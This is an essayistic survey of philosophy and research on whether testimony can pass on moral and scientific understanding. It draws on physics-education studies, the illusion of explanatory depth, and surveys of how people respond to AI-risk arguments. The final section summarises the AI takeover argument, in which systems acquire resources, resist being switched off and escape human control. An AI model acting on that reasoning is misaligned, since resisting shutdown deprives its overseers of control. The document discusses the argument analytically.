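In these cases the hearer gets a verdict without the reason for it. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, consider hearers who also get the reason. A worker learns from someone she trusts that solidarity with fellow union members supports going on strike now. She doesn't see why solidarity supports striking despite the considerations against it, and she couldn't judge a slightly different case. Hills accepts that the worker can know this reason by testimony but denies that she can act for it. Jones and Schroeter think she can do both, although they agree with Hills that virtue requires understanding.

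The worker may care a great deal about solidarity and go on strike because of it, but how much weight she gives it this time depends on her informant. If he had told her that solidarity didn't justify this strike, she would have gone to work. So she acts from a good motive but can't tell when she should act on it. It is hard to say whether that is enough for moral worth, but she is clearly better placed than Hills's third shopkeeper, who has no idea what makes giving the right change right.

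Jones and Schroeter think more than individual credit is at stake, because people often have to decide things together. In one of their examples, a dean sits on a committee appointing a philosopher. The members have agreed to look for philosophical excellence, and the philosophers argue that one candidate clearly has the most of it. The dean can't appreciate their arguments, so he threatens to block the appointment, and believes he is being conscientious. Jones and Schroeter sum up his attitude as "convince me, or you must be wrong". They think people who are good at one kind of moral judgement easily fall into this attitude, because they assume they must be good at the other kinds too.

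The dean's case shows how insisting on one's own understanding can go wrong, but he would not always be right to defer to the philosophers. If they were promoting a friend, they might make the same arguments, and he would find them just as unconvincing. He needs evidence about their reliability that doesn't depend on following their arguments.

Some hearers do see the force of the reason they are given. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd applies his idea of slotting in new information to such moral cases. In his example, Sascha thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because their lives matter more than the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him he shouldn't, because they are really smart, and he understands at once why. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when what the hearer already grasps plays a significant part in explaining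 and justifying the result, and he thinks moral understanding gained this way can support morally worthy action.

This is a good counterexample to the claim that moral understanding can never come from testimony. But Sascha only has to take on trust that cuttlefish are intelligent, which is a fact about animals, and Hills never objected to trusting people about facts like that. Boyd's other main example involves a moral claim. A girl who knows why it is wrong to hit her sister has just hit her brother, and her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. Boyd says that the girl's belief still depends partly on her mother, since she would give it up if she stopped trusting her mother's moral advice. But if she sees that her brother feels pain as her sister does, it is not obvious why she would give it up. Fileva argues more generally that someone who understands well enough why a moral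 claim is true no longer believes it on another person's word.

Neither example helps Eleanor, whose friend offered no reasons. Boyd leaves open whether there is something wrong with purely deferential cases like hers.

### What moral understanding involves

All these arguments assume some view of what moral understanding is. In *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (Croce 2019), Emily, a scholar of ethics, tells a new student, Peter, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. Peter has every reason to trust her. Hills would say he knows why plagiarism is wrong but doesn't understand why unless he thinks it through. Sliwa would say he just needs more knowledge. Emily can rule out more explanations than he can, and she knows how stealing applies to words and ideas. On this view, she could tell him all this, perhaps over several conversations, and then he would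 understand too.

Croce objects that Sliwa's view makes it hard to say how much knowledge is enough, and that Peter might believe everything Emily tells him without seeing how anyone can steal something that its owner still has. But Croce also thinks that understanding that involves grasping can sometimes pass from speaker to hearer, so he advises both sides to stop using testimony to decide whether moral understanding is a kind of knowledge.

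Sliwa developed her view that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. She objects that Hills's six abilities, which mostly concern giving and following explanations and drawing conclusions, leave out the importance of first-hand experience. Her 2012 paper suggests that, through experience, a student from a minority group may be better than her white classmates at telling whether a remark is racist, and someone with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness.

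A person might reliably recognise racist remarks without being able to explain what is racist about them. Croce describes a dispute about whether such a person can be fully virtuous. Intellectualists hold that moral virtue requires being able to explain one's reasons, and anti-intellectualists deny this. The dispute matters for theories such as Zagzebski's exemplarism, which explains moral goodness by starting from people we admire. Croce argues that she can't stay neutral and that her theory fits better with anti-intellectualism. If he is right, some of the best moral judges may be unable to explain their verdicts, so other people would have to take their word or learn by watching them.

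Judgements that people can't explain are also a problem for Hills. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a man in front of it to save the same five. Philosophers have found it very hard to explain the difference, yet, as Fileva points out, few of them object when people rely on their own intuitions about such cases. If Eleanor's only fault were that she lacks understanding, relying on an intuition one can't explain should seem just as bad. Hills could reply that the intuition is a direct response to the moral reasons, while Eleanor responds to her friend. But this reply works only if people can respond to reasons they can't state, which suggests that the ability to explain matters less to virtue than Hills's list implies.

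Laura Callahan holds that moral understanding includes feeling and motivation as well as intellectual grasp. This would help explain why Eleanor's new belief seems second-rate, since she might accept that eating meat is wrong and feel nothing when she orders a steak. Robert Howell similarly thinks that a belief taken on trust may not fit with a person's feelings and other judgements. Hills's reply to Howell, which also applies to Callahan, is that some people are moved to act by what they are told, and others see for themselves that something is right but don't much care.

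In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) separates caring from a further kind of understanding. A hedge fund manager plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise its price. He knows that this is wrong and can explain why: he couldn't justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't see its wrongness as a reason not to do it, and concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money. Dishaw compares him with a weaker-willed manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but does it anyway. Only the weaker-willed manager understands how an action's being wrong bears on what to do. On Callahan's view, the weaker-willed manager would presumably lack some moral understanding too, because he isn't suitably motivated.

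Dishaw also discusses Sliwa's example of Anna, a journalist about to leave for a dangerous region. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, and if she doesn't, she will have to lie. She thinks hard and decides to lie, which Dishaw stipulates is the wrong decision. She can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, and she doesn't believe that telling the truth is right. Still, she clearly understands a good deal about her situation. Anna is almost the reverse of Eleanor, who has the right answer (if her friend is right) but doesn't see what counts for or against it. A friend who told Anna the right answer would correct her decision, and she would still see for herself why it was a hard one.

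### Which reasons are special to morality

Several of the reasons for thinking that Eleanor should work things out for herself would apply to any subject. The question may be controversial, as with the disputed Monet, or the informant may be doubtful or biased. A person who knows only the answer will also have trouble with new cases, whether they involve plagiarism or wiring. People sometimes defer from bad motives outside morality too. Sliwa describes a man in a laboratory who lets his partner interpret all the data so that he can blame the partner for any mistakes.

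The reasons that come from moral worth and character, by contrast, would apply to Eleanor even if her friend were certain to be right and no new case ever came up. The expectation that people have appropriate feelings about what they do would also still apply. Another reason concerns other people. In a case of Philip Nickel's that Boyd discusses, a man asks a friend for a loan to pay his rent. The friend worries that he will spend it on drugs, asks her mother what to do, and turns him down on her mother's advice. If he asks why, "because my mother told me so" is a poor answer, since he might fairly expect a reason from the person who refused him. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, denies that moral testimony raises any distinctive puzzle, but he too thinks that the legitimacy of moral testimony is as much a moral or political question as an epistemological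 one.

These reasons don't apply to questions of fact, even when lives depend on the answer. Suppose an engineer tells a woman that the dam above her village is about to fail, and she gets her neighbours out. Her ignorance of dams doesn't make her action less worthy. She understands why people should leave a valley that is going to flood, and she relies on the engineer only for the fact that it will. If the cars can't hold everyone, the villagers face a moral question about who should go first. Hills's argument applies to that question, but it doesn't give them a reason to work out for themselves whether the dam will hold.

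If engineers disagree about the dam, the woman has a reason not to simply take one engineer's word. But the disagreement doesn't make her own opinion any more reliable. If she inspects the wall herself and sees nothing wrong, she learns very little unless she knows what a failing dam looks like.

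## What experiments on explanation and teaching show

An engineer who wanted someone to understand why a dam was failing would have to explain it, and the explanation might not work. Researchers in physics education have measured for decades how much students understand after different kinds of teaching. Psychologists have tested whether people can tell when they understand something, and have studied how ordinary speakers use "knows" and "understands".

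Most of this evidence bears on pessimism only indirectly. To test it directly, an experimenter would have to tell people something and then measure their knowledge and understanding separately. The researchers mostly had other aims, such as finding better ways to teach.

### Lectures and active classes

Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, gathered results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. At the start and end of each course, students took a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, either the Force Concept Inventory or an older test like it. Someone who has never studied physics can follow the questions. The wrong answers come from interviews and are very tempting, so a student with a mistaken idea of motion may score below the 20% expected from guessing.

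Hake compared the courses by their normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

gain = (final average − initial average) ÷ (100 − initial average)

For example, a class that goes from 40% to 54% has gained 14 of a possible 60 points, a gain of about 0.23. That was the average in the 14 courses that Hake calls traditional, which relied mainly on lectures, labs with set instructions and exams of routine problems. In the other 48 courses, students did a substantial amount of work that gave them immediate feedback through discussion with each other or the instructor. These courses averaged 0.48, which would take the same class from 40% to about 69%.

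Hake also describes an earlier study in which Halloun and Hestenes compared four professors with very different teaching styles at Arizona State University. The students gained about the same amount whichever professor they had. Conventional teaching changed very little of the common-sense beliefs about motion they arrived with. Someone who thinks a moving object needs a force to keep it moving can hear Newton's laws clearly stated and still think so.

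Still, students in the traditional courses did improve. If nobody could come to understand anything by being told, a course made up mostly of lectures should barely change scores on a test of understanding. The gain of 0.23 therefore counts against the strongest form of pessimism, though less than it might seem to, because the students also did labs and practice problems, and some probably worked out at home what they had missed in the lecture, as Gordon did with her diagrams of anomalous monism. We also can't tell from a class average whether everyone learned a little or a few students learned a lot.

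The better results of the active courses also don't show that telling doesn't work, because those courses were full of talk. Students could say what they thought and find out at once whether it was wrong, so whoever they were talking to had a chance to learn what they were missing. This fits Grimm's view that success depends on how well prepared the hearer is for a particular explanation. Activity didn't guarantee large gains, since seven of the 48 active courses had gains below 0.3, as all the traditional ones did. Hake attributes the weakest results to problems such as poorly trained instructors and students who had no grade incentive to take the activities seriously.

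Hake's courses were not a random sample. He asked for data at talks and by email, and he admits that instructors with poor results were less likely to send them. He says he was trying to find out whether active methods can do much better than traditional ones, not to measure how well the average course works.

In *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics*, Freeman, Eddy and colleagues (2014) combined 225 studies comparing lecturing with at least some active learning in undergraduate courses. They defined lecturing as continuous exposition by the teacher. The active learning classes ranged from those that spent 10–15% of the time on questions answered with handheld clickers to those with no lectures.

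Active learning raised test scores by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 68th percentile of a lecture class. Average failure rates were 33.8% with lectures and 21.8% with active learning. The effect was similar (0.51) in the 16 experiments that used random assignment or a crossover design, so weak study design doesn't seem to explain the result. However, the instructors who used active learning had all volunteered, and other teachers might not do as well with it.

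The two groups' results overlap a good deal. By the same figures, about two-thirds of the students in lecture classes passed, and about a third did better than the middle student in an active class.

Freeman and colleagues found that active learning made a bigger difference on concept inventories, which mostly look for known misconceptions, than on instructors' own exams, which put more weight on mastering the content or solving quantitative problems. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of test measure different skills. A pessimist might say that lectures pass on the content of a course well enough but are much worse at passing on an understanding of it.

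But concept inventories usually go through more checks for validity and reliability than course exams do, so they may just be better at detecting a difference. They also don't separate understanding from knowledge very well. A student who chooses the wrong answer about a moving object usually believes something false, so he lacks knowledge as well as understanding.

This research shows that explanation often fails, but it doesn't show that explanation must fail. If 200 students leave a lecture without understanding it, those who believe testimony can pass on understanding can say that the students lacked the background or that the lecture was bad. Those who disagree can say that any students who did understand worked out the crucial part themselves while listening. Test scores alone aren't enough to settle this dispute, but they do show that teachers have little reason to assume a class has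 understood something just because they explained it clearly.

### The feeling of having learned

Students may also misjudge how much they have learned. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to either active classes or lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups had the same content and handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

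According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the students who heard lectures agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", enjoyed the class more and thought better of the instructor. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same results, with almost 150 Harvard undergraduates taking part. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how much students felt they learned and how much they did learn partly to the greater mental effort that active classes require. If students take effort as a sign that they aren't learning, a smooth explanation will seem to have taught them more than it did.

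The result shows that the strength of students' feeling of having learned can be a bad guide to which of two explanations worked better. It doesn't refute Zagzebski's claim that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Students in the active classes still felt that they had learned something, and they rated how much they had learned from a whole class, not whether they understood any particular point.

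The pattern has not appeared in every later study. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021) reports a similar gap in a survey, where 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. This was not an experiment, so the classes may have differed in other ways. But in the randomised trial reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (2024), students took both kinds of class and felt that they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that these students, who already had a degree and a year of medical school, may have been better at judging their own learning, or that the material may explain the difference. The Harvard result may therefore hold mainly for beginners, who are also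 the people most likely to need a long explanation.

### Zippers and snow

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested people's judgements of their own understanding more directly in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of the items worked. They then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

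People gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain the items than they had before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers have since found it in experts and in children. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 people. (Researchers preregister a study by recording their plans before they collect the data, so they can't change the analysis afterwards to get a better result.)

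The overestimate is smaller for facts such as the capitals of countries, for the plots of films, and for procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004) write in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults assess themselves much more accurately in these areas. This asymmetry between knowledge and understanding concerns how well people judge what they have, whereas the one pessimists claim concerns how they got it. It still matters to anyone listening to an explanation. You can check whether you know the capital of Austria by trying to recall it. But when you wonder whether you understand a zipper, you may picture the slider and the teeth and stop there, without noticing that you don't know what makes the teeth lock.

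Part of the overestimate may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that a person who asks how a wireless speaker works may only want to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, someone who rates his understanding of can openers highly may mean that he can open a can, in which case he judged his understanding correctly but misread the experimenter's question.

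In three preregistered experiments, Meyers and colleagues (2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*) found that trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Nobody discovers a gap in their understanding of snow by writing about zippers, so this result doesn't fit the usual account, in which people discover particular gaps when they try to explain something. Perhaps they reasonably conclude that if they were wrong about zippers, they are probably wrong about other things too. Or perhaps the failure just lowers their confidence, in which case the second rating could be too low. A fall in the ratings therefore doesn't by itself measure how inaccurate the first rating was.

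These results help explain why Hills's list of abilities is useful even to people who doubt that every item on it is part of understanding. Trying to explain something, or to answer a new question about it, gives people evidence of how well they understand it that they don't get from just feeling that they understand it.

Testimony can also produce the feeling of understanding with no explanation at all. Medical Xpress (2016) reported an experiment in which 257 volunteers read brief descriptions of phenomena, along with a reminder that a description is not an explanation. Those who were told that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding at 1.67 on average, compared with 1.43 for the others. The difference is small, and both groups gave low ratings, but learning only that somebody else understood made people feel that they understood a little more themselves. If the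 father in Pritchard's story had told his son only that the fire brigade knew exactly what had happened, the boy might have felt slightly less puzzled without learning anything about the fire.

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022) argues that learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them, because they assume that if they can follow what they observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people partly count as known whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI system, and that they may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust the source. It predicts that these illusions will grow as information becomes easier to access. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure what people can do with an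 explanation a chatbot has given them.

### Explaining a policy

If people hold strong opinions partly because they think they understand an issue, showing them that they don't might make them less certain. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* by asking people to explain in detail how complex policies work. A supporter of a carbon tax, for example, would have to explain how the tax affects prices, how prices affect what people buy, and how those purchases affect emissions.

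They reported that after giving such explanations, people rated their understanding of the policies lower and their attitudes towards the policies became more moderate. Neither happened when people listed reasons for their preferences instead. A person can give plenty of reasons for supporting a carbon tax (it's fair, polluters should pay, economists like it) without knowing how it would reduce emissions.

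The first effect has held up much better than the second. Crawford and Ruscio ran preregistered replications in 2021, including two close repeats of the experiment that compared explanations with reasons, with 306 and 405 participants. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions showed no statistically significant moderation. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records both this study and Walker and colleagues' *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (2023) as failures to replicate the original.

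The claim that explaining a policy moderates people's views is therefore doubtful, although many people still repeat it. The fall in people's ratings of their own understanding did replicate, so the failed replications don't show that people judge their understanding of policies accurately.

One of the two effects might occur without the other because people's beliefs may not depend on their understanding. Someone who supports a carbon tax because she trusts the economists who recommend it has no need to change her mind when she finds that she can't explain how it works. Likewise, the passenger who believes that his train is late doesn't give up this belief when he realises that he has no idea how the railway schedules its trains. Other people may base their views on values or party loyalty, which an exercise about mechanisms doesn't affect. The replications don't show which of these explanations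 is right.

### When people say that someone understands

Hazlett suggested testing Hills's claim that people naturally say someone knows why but doesn't understand why. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015), in *Depth and deference*, had already done something similar. They quote Pritchard's house fire example and note that philosophers' intuitions about such cases may not match other people's.

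In their first experiment, participants read about a man named Richard who has learned a few facts about Mercury and general relativity. In one version, someone has told him that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit, but he couldn't answer any follow-up questions about this. In the other, he has learned much more about both subjects, but nobody has told him that the theory explains the oddities and he has never made the connection. Each participant then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with one statement, either that Richard knows why the orbit has these oddities or that he understands why.

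People gave Richard little credit for knowing why or understanding why when he had never made the connection. When he had heard the correct explanation but could say nothing more about it, they gave him more credit overall, but were readier to say that he knew why than that he understood why. In later experiments, this difference shrank as his explanation became deeper. Wilkenfeld and colleagues conclude that people require more explanatory depth to say that someone understands why than to say that someone knows why.

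This supports Pritchard's use of the house fire and counts against Hazlett's suspicion that only a philosophical theory makes the boy seem to know why. But it doesn't quite confirm what Hills said. No participant rated both statements, so nobody had to say that Richard knew why but didn't understand why. The average ratings could also differ even if many people thought he did neither.

The sample has a weakness too. The researchers kept 142 participants and excluded another 188 because they had not consented, had not finished, or had wrongly answered at least one question checking their reading. Participants who read the story this carefully may not speak quite as most people do. The analysis comparing the two versions of the story covers only 92 people, because some of the others read a third version.

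Sliwa could also accept the results, since on her view people might well use "understands" for those who know more about why something is so. Wilkenfeld and colleagues say their findings count against a simple equation of knowing why with understanding why, but understanding why could require more knowledge without being a different kind of state. The story also stipulates that Richard can't answer further questions, so participants were judging a badly prepared hearer. Their answers don't show what they would say about the passengers at Paddington.

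Wilkenfeld and colleagues think that people use the word "understands" to pick out experts they can consult about related problems. They found that participants who were more willing to say that someone understood were also more willing to defer to that person as a potential expert. On this view, people hesitate to say that the boy understands why the house burned down because they wouldn't ask him about the frayed cord on the heater. The correlation doesn't establish that the word serves this purpose, since people might first judge that the boy doesn't understand and therefore decide not to ask him.

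## Why long explanations of AI risk leave readers unconvinced

The son in Pritchard's story believes what his father tells him, but readers often follow a long explanation of catastrophic risk from AI to the end and still don't believe its conclusion. If testimony can't pass on understanding, that might be why. The first question, though, is how many readers remain unconvinced, and of what.

A common version of the argument for AI risk has four steps. First, companies will build AI systems far more capable than people. Second, nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem). Third, almost any goal would give a system a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, since a system that is off can't achieve anything (instrumental convergence). Fourth, people couldn't stop a system that was far more capable than they are.

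### How much arguments change minds

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The poll had four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Each person estimated how likely advanced AI is to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling the argument was, and then estimated the likelihood again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3%.

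One of the eleven arguments was a control. It began like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it third most compelling, although it was third worst at raising estimates. Perhaps they found the claim about music convincing and didn't ask what it had to do with extinction. In any case, people can call an argument compelling without noticing whether it supports its conclusion.

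In the first round of its poll, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. When later rounds left the counterarguments out, estimates rose overall. This is weak evidence, because the first round was tiny and AI Impacts calls the whole poll "small and scrappy". But it suggests that a writer who deals fairly with objections may persuade fewer people than one who leaves them out.

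Before reading anything, few of the people polled dismissed the risk. They put it at 24% on average, with a median of 11%, though the figures depended a good deal on whether they answered with buttons, a slider or a text box.

Stories may raise concern more easily than arguments. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI harm, such as a deepfake or the design of a chemical weapon. Every story raised concern, and stories about an individual victim raised it more than versions with statistics. But people can find a story alarming without following any argument, and these stories were not about extinction.

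Experts' views barely changed either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, most of them academics. Each spent less than five minutes reading one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

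Newer evidence comes from a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with a moderator for about 35, and then took audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave to the same survey before and after the event. The average estimate of the risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer both times.

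Newcomers shifted the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine went up and none went down. None of the ten self-described experts went up, and two went down. The event clearly changed some minds, but the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they started out much more worried than most people. The speaker was also one of the two researchers, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how many people gave the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

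None of these people had read a long explanation as part of the study. The closest thing to a test of long explanations is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. The 11 sceptics included nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In an earlier tournament, all 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The researchers found the 11 concerned participants mostly through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, and expected them to give figures above 10%.

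The sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and other recommended material. They questioned AI risk experts in group sessions, debated the concerned participants online, and met them one to one on video calls every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response of governments and the public to AI.

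Eighty hours of explanation produced little change, but the researchers had picked sceptics who had already considered the question and weren't worried, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary readers who are new to the subject. The project is also more than three years old. The team returned to it in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), but nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with participants arguing about current AI systems.

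It is also unclear how many people count as unconvinced. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the risk of extinction or something similarly bad. They also cite a poll that year in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a sentence taken from a public statement whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So plenty of people accept that the risk is serious. Long explanations more often fail to move readers from thinking a catastrophe could happen to thinking it probably will.

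### The missing premise about trust

Pessimism doesn't predict this failure by itself. It predicts readers like the boy, who believe that AI is dangerous because someone they trust told them so, but who can't see why. To explain readers who don't believe it, a pessimist needs a longer argument:

1. A reader can come to believe a conclusion either by taking the writer's word for it or by judging the reasons.
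2. Experts disagree about AI risk, so a sensible reader won't take one writer's word for it.
3. To find the reasons convincing on their merits, the reader must grasp how they support the conclusion.
4. A written explanation often doesn't give readers that grasp.
5. So many readers will finish the explanation unconvinced.

Only the fourth step involves pessimism, and it requires only the weak version, that hearers without the right preparation often fail to grasp what someone tells them. The argument depends mostly on the second step. If readers all trusted the writer, they would believe without understanding, as many people believe that a vaccine works without knowing any immunology.

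The second step has some merit. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes Karnofsky, who once wrote that no mainstream field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He added that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A reader who accepts this has no neutral authority to consult. The people who have thought longest about the subject are likely to have found it worrying, much as the people who know most about a religion tend to believe in it.

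A finding from AI Impacts may also support the second step, but it is ambiguous. Of all its arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, which could equally show that readers distrusted the experts or that they deferred to them. A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. The average reader had started at 24%, so someone who trusted the experts completely would have lowered their estimate to 5%.

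Participants in the forecasting project also relied on other people. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. So people do take views about AI on trust, but they choose whom to trust. The second step is more plausible if it is limited to the claim that a reader won't take *this* writer's word while people he trusts at least as much think the writer is wrong.

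Even a reader who judges the reasons for himself has to take some of them on trust. He may see that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being turned off. He can't tell by reasoning alone whether today's training methods produce systems with goals of the relevant sort, or how fast AI will improve. He is like the baseball novice, who had to take his companion's word that the next batter was weak. If he doesn't trust the writer on these points, he can grasp the whole argument and remain unconvinced.

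### Four kinds of reader

Whether readers grasp the argument is therefore a separate question from whether they believe its conclusion. Grasping the argument here means being able to follow it, restate it and say which of its claims depend on which others. Understanding why AI will cause a catastrophe is different because it is factive, meaning that nobody can understand why AI will cause one unless it will.

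| | Believes the conclusion | Doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Grasps the argument | A safety researcher who can say how the danger would change if AI improved slowly | A forecaster who can explain instrumental convergence but thinks that killing everyone is too hard |
| Doesn't grasp it | A man who is worried because a famous scientist is worried | A woman who thinks the argument is that computers will become conscious and turn evil, as in films |

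The man who trusts the famous scientist is the kind of reader pessimists would expect. Some of the newcomers at Harvard may have been like him. The newcomers' confidence in their answers rose by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares think the link between rising estimates and rising confidence suggests that people felt they saw the issue more clearly. They may be right, but the Harvard physics students' feeling of having learned was a poor guide to how much they had learned. An hour of good talk can leave people convinced and feeling clearer without much grasp of the argument.

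The five-step argument explains why the woman who is thinking of films is unconvinced. She hasn't grasped how the reasons are supposed to work, and she won't take the conclusion on trust. If most unconvinced readers are like her, the difficulty of passing on understanding may be an important reason long explanations fail to convince. It isn't if most are like the forecaster, who already understands everything an explanation could teach him.

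### Other reasons for not believing

The simplest explanation for why the forecaster is unconvinced is that he thinks one of the premises is false. There is good evidence that people who talk about AI risk in public disagree in this way. In a version of *Why They Disagree* (2025) that covers episodes up to March 2026, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract arguments from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-running interview series. They paired worried and reassuring arguments about existential risk and looked for the points where each pair disagreed. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain when the others were settled.

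About two-thirds of the roots were disagreements about causes (40.1%) or forecasts (25.7%). Only 11.1% were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but their forecasts differ. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, and that people won't get a second chance if one escapes control.

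This fits the view that sceptics understand the argument and reject a premise, but the method could hardly have shown anything else, because it looks for incompatible claims. If a guest rejected a claim because he had misunderstood it, the models would still record a disagreement about causes. Also, most of the guests are experts or close to it, and readers of a long essay may not be.

In the forecasting project, both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens. The median concerned participant answered 2045, and the median sceptic answered 2450.

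Modest disagreements about each premise can add up to an enormous disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and that two readers understand all five equally well. One gives each a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, so he puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The other gives each a 25% chance and gets 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. These are close to the figures the two groups started with. A writer might assume from the 0.1% that the second reader can't have followed the argument, when that reader only thinks each step is fairly unlikely.

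Concerned participants would object to the set-up, because one of their main points was that *avoiding* extinction also requires many things to go right. If they are correct, multiplying the steps to catastrophe is misleading, because there may be many routes to it and the second reader has considered only one. A reader could follow every premise and still miss this disagreement about the argument's structure.

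Another possibility is that the argument is unsound, in which case careful readers ought to be unconvinced, however long the explanation. No survey can settle whether the argument is sound. The reactions of well-informed people might be a clue, since they should be best at spotting a mistake, but those reactions conflict. At Harvard the self-described experts were the only group in which nobody became more worried, while in Field's survey the people who knew most about AI safety worried most. However, there were only ten experts at Harvard, and Field's result may reflect the fact that people who are already worried about AI have more reason to learn about AI safety.

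Some readers can't find a mistake in an argument but still don't believe its conclusion. In his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading unorthodox histories of the ancient world. He believed the author until he read the critics, then believed the critics until he read the author's reply, and so on. He concluded that if you can't tell good arguments from bad ones on a subject, it may be wise not to let them change your mind. A reader who follows this policy may fully understand an argument about AI risk and still not be persuaded by it.

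Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that the forecasting project's sceptics tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting, whereas the concerned group gave them more weight. One commenter on that summary suggests that the concerned group had little choice, because people who predict a break with precedent have to argue at length. They have to explain why this time is different, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like this has ever happened.

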